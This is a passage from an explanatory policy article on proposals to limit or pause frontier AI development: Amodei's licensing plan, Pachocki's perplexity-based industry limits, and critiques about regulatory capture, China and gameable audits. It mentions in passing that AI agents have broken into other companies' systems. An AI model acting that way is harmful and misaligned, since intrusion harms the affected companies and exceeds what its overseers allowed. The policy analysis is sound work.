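The United States could not quickly pass a law to force a stop. The Democrats won the midterm elections in November, and Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House of Representatives, had said AI regulation would be a priority. But Trump opposes broad restrictions, and a bill needs either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

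Others think the plan is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, which Casar describes as AI too powerful for humans to control. As with a licensing system, officials would need a test to tell which models are too powerful, and they would need it before anyone finished building such a model.

### Pachocki's common limits

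On 22 November, eight days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post proposing that developers agree among themselves on limits to how capable their models may become. They would commit not to cross the first limit until researchers could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet "a certain concrete milestone", according to *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* in The Straits Times. He thought AI might drive fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that monitoring might not keep up. Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

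Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, a small unit of text. To calculate it, a tester finds the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then divides 1 by that mean. If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, so on average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), a news report on the proposal.

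A limit based on perplexity would avoid some of the problems developers have had with capability thresholds. Developers already calculate perplexity during training, so they could tell when a model was approaching the limit. Perplexity doesn't depend on how skilfully anyone prompts the model or what tools it has, so evaluators would have less to argue about. The limit would apply to general ability, so nobody would have to prove that a model can make a weapon.

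But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a model can become more dangerous without predicting ordinary text any better. Reasoning models, for instance, improved largely through reinforcement learning and longer thinking. A developer could keep to a perplexity limit during pretraining and then make the model much better at hacking. Pachocki's phrase "perplexity and other measurements" allows for measurements that could catch this, but they would bring back the arguments that perplexity avoids.

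Developers would also have to agree on a single test text, kept secret so that no model had trained on it. They would have to measure uncertainty per character instead of per token, because companies divide text into tokens differently and a model that uses longer tokens has to predict more text with each token. Somebody would need access to every company's unreleased models to run the test.

A common limit would address the fear of rivals that made Anthropic give up its promise. But an agreement among competitors to hold back better products may need protection from antitrust law, and it would have to include companies that do not want it. Pachocki did not specify the first limit or a date, and until he does, a company can endorse the idea without giving anything up. Altman connected the idea to the White House Accord, in which the companies had agreed to set standards, but the accord provided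 no way to punish a company that crossed the limit.

### Capture, rivals and judges

Critics of Amodei's plan say its rules would benefit big companies because only they could afford to comply. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), an opinion piece on his September essay, argues that large firms absorb compliance costs and influence standards more easily than newcomers. It recalls that OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, and says the fears of the time now look quaint. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai called the June proposals partly a strategic tool for strengthening Anthropic's position.

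Amodei's interests don't show that he is wrong, and his June draft would exempt start-ups with both modest revenue and modest research budgets, which answers part of the objection. The rules would be hardest on a company just above the exemption limits, which would have the same duties as Anthropic but fewer staff. The GPT-2 example is a fair warning about false alarms, but the danger in that case was a prediction, whereas agents have now broken into other companies' systems.

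Politicians seem at least as likely as companies to capture an agency that can block models. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested CAISSI as the body that might decide when a pause is warranted. CAISSI's staff now report informally to the White House, whose policy is to win the AI race. A president could use the power to block models against a company that had offended him, or decline to use it against one he favored. The agency would be harder to misuse if it had a fixed-term director, published criteria and a right of appeal to the courts, and the law would have to include all of these from the start.

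The objection about foreign rivals is that a long enough delay would give China the lead if American developers had to stop and Chinese ones did not. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Two 90-day delays would use up a six-month lead if they stopped all progress, though the wait Amodei proposes would use up less. He would also limit chip exports, among other measures, to slow China down. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger and supports three bills on chips for the same purpose.

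Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in stopping together. Alberto reports that Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American hegemony. The essay's emphasis on export controls made that reaction predictable. Asking China to cooperate on safety while denying it chips may be justified, but it gives Chinese leaders a reason to distrust the safety proposal.

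Sudden American orders can also push other countries to build rival AI models. According to Fortune, the suspension of Fable 5 worried politicians around the world and strengthened calls for countries to build their own AI. Those models would be outside American control. A predictable law might drive away fewer foreign customers than an unpredictable order.

The hardest objection is about the tests themselves. Mowshowitz supports the plan's demand for audits but asks who would do them and who would decide whether a report was good enough. He doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and he thinks Anthropic could game one too. Companies already test their models before release, but it matters more whether failing a test has consequences, and he wanted Anthropic to explain how the plan would ensure that.

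Aviation, which Amodei uses as a model, illustrates the danger. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, partly because they understood the aircraft best. Two crashes then killed 346 people. AI companies likewise know their own products best, and under the June draft the developer would hire its evaluator. An agency could make evaluators less dependent on developers by assigning them and collecting the fees itself.

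Judging a model well also takes time. If an agency spent 11 weeks on each frontier model, as METR did on its study of Anthropic, it would cause a longer delay than Anthropic's own six weeks. If it worked faster, it would often have to decide on evidence as uncertain as that from Anthropic's planning trial for Opus 4.

A law therefore has to specify whether a model can be released when the evidence of danger is unclear. Under the AI Act, the Commission needs a serious and substantiated concern before it can order a developer to reduce a risk found in its evaluation, so doubt tends to favour release. In his June essay, Amodei proposed blocking models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which suggests that the developer would have to show that its model meets them. His November wording is closer to the European rule. It would block a model that has reached a threshold without adequate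 protection, so somebody would first have to establish that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic's experience of testing models for biological-weapons and automated-research capabilities suggests that this could take most of a year. A law could instead allow a regulator to act when a developer cannot rule the danger out. Anthropic and OpenAI applied that standard voluntarily in 2025, but under such a law the regulator would decide whether it had been met, rather than the company.
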